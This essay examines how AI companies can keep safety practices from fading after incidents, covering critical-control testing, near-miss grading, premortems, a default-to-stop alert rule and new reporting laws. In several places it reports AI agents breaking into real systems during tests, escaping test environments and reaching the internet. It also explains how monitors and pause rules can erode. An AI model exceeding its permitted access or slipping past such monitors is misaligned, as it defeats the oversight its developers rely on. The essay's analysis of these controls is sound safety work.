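If the pattern holds for AI companies, safety staff can get the most approved in the months after an incident. OpenAI was probably more willing to delay its training runs in August 2026 than it will be in two years. Staff who want the caution to last should use those months to get safeguards that don't depend on anyone remembering the incident, such as a budget, a written rule or a monitor that engineers can't easily switch off.

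### When more rules stop helping

Written rules preserve lessons, but an organization that adds one after every incident eventually has too many. In a 2001 paper on "almost totally safe" transport systems, the safety researcher René Amalberti argued that accident rates level off at roughly one catastrophe in ten million operations. At that point, adding procedures, incident reports and checks of staff skills no longer lowers the rate, although dropping the existing ones might make the system less safe.

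Incident reports mostly describe kinds of failure that people already recognize. Once an industry has dealt with those, the next disaster is likely to come from an unfamiliar combination of small weaknesses. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) expects future accidents in which the relevant rules were in place and perhaps nobody made an identifiable error. He also thinks strict standardization leaves operators less able to cope with surprises.

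A rule that reduces one risk can increase another. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) gives blood donation as an example. Restrictions on donors cut the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from donated blood tenfold, but they also excluded so many donors that hospitals may run short of blood for injured patients.

The evidence for a fixed limit is mixed. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), from the airline association IATA, reports that airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. The accident rate fell by about 65%, even though the industry was already very safe. However, these figures count accidents in general, while Amalberti was writing about catastrophes. Searle also partly agrees with Amalberti, because fewer accidents leave the industry with fewer to learn from.

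Park (2022), in *How Safe Are the Australian Aviation Safety Regulations*, reports that Australia's aviation safety regulations grew from 550,000 words to 1.8 million in about 20 years. Civilian accidents also increased, although aircraft flew about as many hours as before. Regulators often write rules in response to accidents, so this doesn't show that the rules caused them, but it is hard to see much benefit from the longer regulations.

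Amalberti's argument is about industries that are already almost totally safe, so it probably doesn't yet apply to most of the work at AI companies. In the summer of 2026, three of these companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Amalberti thinks the right methods depend on how safe an organization already is. In a young industry with obvious gaps, basic rules and incident reports should still prevent a lot of harm.

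### Testing the controls that matter most

The simplest measure is to count major hazards separately from minor ones. Suppose a company's minor incidents fall from 1,000 a year to 800, while escapes from test environments double from five to ten. The total falls by 19%, and a manager who sees only that figure will think safety has improved. Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues (2007) argue in *Errors and Failures* that organizations, left to themselves, tend to work on whatever is easiest to grasp, including minor events, rather than on major accidents.

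Most of the evidence for measuring catastrophic risk separately from everyday safety comes from accident investigations. BP's managers took low injury rates as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control. Separate figures on explosion risk would have contradicted that belief, though the managers might not have acted on them. An AI company could track the hours each monitor was off, the share of deliberately planted dangers that reviewers caught, and the time from an alert to a pause. These numbers can change every week, even if a catastrophe never happens.

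A critical control is a safeguard whose failure would by itself make a catastrophe much more likely. A company could keep a short list of these controls and give each one a named owner and a regular test. Test frequency matters a great deal. If a filter fails without anyone noticing once every two years on average, and someone tests it once a year and repairs it at once, it will be out of action about 21% of the time. Weekly testing would reduce that to about 0.5%, or less than two days a year.

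This calculation assumes that the test always detects the failure. A dull, repetitive ritual is plainly worth having here, because the test works even if the engineer who runs it is bored. A weekly test would probably have found the fault in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters within days. The case for this measure rests on arithmetic and incidents like that one, rather than on comparisons between companies with and without such tests.

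A named owner for each control also gives people someone to tell when they notice a warning sign. Before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI knew different parts of the warning. An owner of the control "agents in tests can't reach the internet" would have been the obvious person to tell in late May.

To give near misses enough attention, a company can grade each event by the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed and by how many safeguards were left to prevent it. An AI agent that reaches the open internet and does nothing there has caused less harm than a chatbot that insults 100 customers, but it has come much closer to a catastrophe. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, consider near-miss systems important in the airline, nuclear and chemical industries.

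In experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people judge a near miss largely by its harmless outcome, so the person who grades an event should ideally not know how it ended. It is much less certain whether graded reports prevent disasters. In the Veterans Affairs study, staff reported more events, but serious harm did not measurably fall.

### Making an objection count

In a premortem, a team imagines before a release that the release has already ended in disaster and writes down how that happened. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems because they make people state risks they would otherwise accept without saying so. They base this advice on their three accident studies and don't test it.

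A company could test for itself whether premortems find more faults than ordinary risk reviews. It could plant several faults in a copy of a test environment, randomly assign teams to one method or the other, and count the faults each team finds. It could also check whether premortems have become a ritual by comparing the lists of imagined disasters from one release to the next. If the models have gained new abilities but the list hasn't changed, the team is probably copying the previous one.

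Barkett and colleagues also want companies to document each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up through a channel separate from the managers under pressure to release. This would have helped on the night before the *Challenger* launch, when people on the call didn't know that the engineers in Utah still objected. But a written answer can also reassure people without resolving the objection. NASA's engineers had spent years writing careful analyses of O-ring damage, and these made everyone more confident.

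*Unsafe at any AUC* suggests that permission to raise a concern doesn't prevent an accident unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue it again under pressure. Before testing a model, an AI company could write down which results would stop its release. A written commitment is harder to explain away than an objection raised two days before the launch.

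The same paper describes experiments on team decisions in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate, a popular shortcut, had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or when others saw it as a procedural exercise. A company would therefore probably do better to find the employee who actually thinks the release is dangerous and give that person time, data and protection from retaliation.

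Independent review is the most ambitious of these measures. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who report outside the chain of managers responsible for releases, and who can delay or stop a release without those managers overruling them. NASA's safety engineers and the regulators of the 737 MAX lacked this independence. The three organizations the Berkeley group studied had some protection from commercial pressure, which also suggests that independence helps. But these are case studies whose outcomes everyone already knew, and independent reviewers may be too far from the work to know where its weak points are.

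### Safety tasks with an end date

An organization could slow the growth of safety clutter by giving every new safety task an expiry date. The task would end after, say, a year unless someone argued for keeping it, so no manager would have to take the blame for abolishing it.

Researchers have not established that removing clutter makes anyone safer. The main danger is that an expiry date favors tasks that catch common problems. A check for a rare hazard may work perfectly and still catch nothing in the year before it expires.

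Renewing a check should therefore depend on whether it catches planted dangers, rather than on how many real ones it has caught. Critical controls shouldn't expire automatically, because a busy week or a vacant job could then end one without anyone deciding to.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that applies several of these ideas. It expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. The new monitors are supposed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause should then come within about an hour of detection. On July 19, responders took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs.

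The more important change is to the burden of proof. Under a default to stop, someone has to show that the activity is safe before it continues, rather than show that it is dangerous before it stops. This changes the outcome only when half an hour isn't long enough to find out whether the activity is safe, which is likely to be common with unfamiliar behavior.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 severe alerts, ten of them real. Within 30 minutes, responders confirm four of the real alerts, wrongly clear one and remain unsure about five. They correctly clear 792 of the 990 false alarms and remain unsure about the other 198.

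| Rule | Real dangers stopped, out of 10 | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless proved dangerous | 4 | 0 |
| Stop unless proved safe | 9 | 198 |
| Stop unless proved safe, after responders become quick to clear alerts | 5 | 50 |

Stopping by default catches five more dangers but adds 198 pauses, or about 40 for each extra danger caught. That many pauses are justified if a missed danger could be a catastrophe, but not if it would only waste some computing time. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to limit the rule to its most severe alerts.

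The last row of the table shows how false alarms could erode the rule. After 100 needless pauses, responders would be under pressure to decide faster, especially if each pause delays colleagues and costs a lot of money. The row assumes that they come to clear 95% of false alarms but also half of the real dangers. The rule would not have changed, but the company would record nearly three-quarters fewer pauses, which managers could easily mistake for progress.

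A company can guard against this by having someone outside the response team recheck a sample of cleared alerts, and by planting test alerts among the real ones. It also has to accept unnecessary pauses as normal. If engineers have to justify an unnecessary pause to an annoyed vice president but never have to justify clearing an alert, they will usually let the run continue.

The rule's wording is also weak because OpenAI's blog post doesn't define a false positive. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an authorized hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but the responders thought they understood why. If staff count an alert as false once they have an explanation for it, the new rule would have let the test continue. A stricter version would require responders to show that the agents had stayed within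 what the test allowed.

OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The restart rules may matter more, because tests resumed two days after the July 5 incident and agents were back on the internet a day later. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. Repeated false alarms wouldn't make an automatic system less responsive, but the people who set its threshold might tire of them and loosen it for everyone at once.

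### Do new laws reward attention or paperwork?

Some of these practices are becoming legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits starting in 2028.

The strongest argument for such laws is that they remain in force even as caution fades. A company may reorganize its safety team or hire executives who never lived through an incident, but it must still file its reports. UT Austin News lists government agencies among the outside forces that push organizations towards accountability, particularly after a major problem.

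A duty to report incidents has a flaw, though, because a company can report only what it finds. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents. One monitors its models closely and finds nine, while the other finds two. The careful company will look more than four times as dangerous in the public record. Deadlines don't help, because in practice they don't apply to incidents nobody has noticed. Anthropic found one of its own incidents about seven months after it happened.

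Publicity can also discourage honest reporting. Amalberti and colleagues write that Florida adopted a constitutional amendment that opened health care providers' internal safety data to the public, and that reports of adverse events then fell. They give no figures, and some of the decline could have other causes. Still, regulators would be wise to ask how hard each company looked as well as what it found. They could require companies to publish the share of seeded dangers that their monitors catch, which would give the careful company in the example some credit.

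Audits could encourage either paperwork or attention to risk, depending on what they test. An auditor who checks that a company has a safety framework and has signed the right forms will reward paperwork, as the auditors of Australia's insulation program did. To reward attention, an auditor can plant a fault and time the response, but this takes more skill and more access, and the companies may resist it.

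Researchers disagree about how much regulators contribute to safety in other industries. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute, Hopkins has argued that "aggressive, knowledgeable watchers" help organizations become highly reliable. Mark Chassin and Jerod Loeb, who study hospital safety, think regulation has played only a modest part. Both views could be correct if most regulators are neither aggressive nor knowledgeable.

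### Can a company install a safety culture?

*Unsafe at any AUC* raises an objection to this kind of advice, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. In this view, a safety culture grows out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power. Culture affects whether people see an action as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain, but someone still has to take that action. A company that copies the visible practices of safe organizations may add meetings and job titles without reducing the pressure to release.

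The hospital studies give this objection some support. Staff ratings of safety culture improved more at the 18 Veterans Affairs facilities than elsewhere, but serious safety events did not differ. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and found no association between an overall score for high-reliability practices and serious harm. Hospitals with a higher score for safety culture did have less harm. Culture may matter more than the practices, or staff may rate it more highly where fewer patients come to harm. The researchers also tested several scores, and 25 hospitals is a small sample.

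The objection is weaker against measures that don't rely on culture. A weekly filter test works even if employees are cynical, provided that someone has to fix the filter when it fails. A rule to stop by default needs more support from the organization, because people can undermine it by overriding it for individual alerts. Written objections and independent reviews need the most support, since they achieve nothing unless senior managers are willing to lose money by acting on them.

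According to the paper, some practices do help, including team training that gets people past hierarchy and rigid roles, but the main condition is that the organization has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. Outsiders can look for evidence of that decision in what a company gives up. OpenAI's pause in training is a real example, but it came after the attack was public. A costly pause over an alert unknown outside the company would be stronger evidence.
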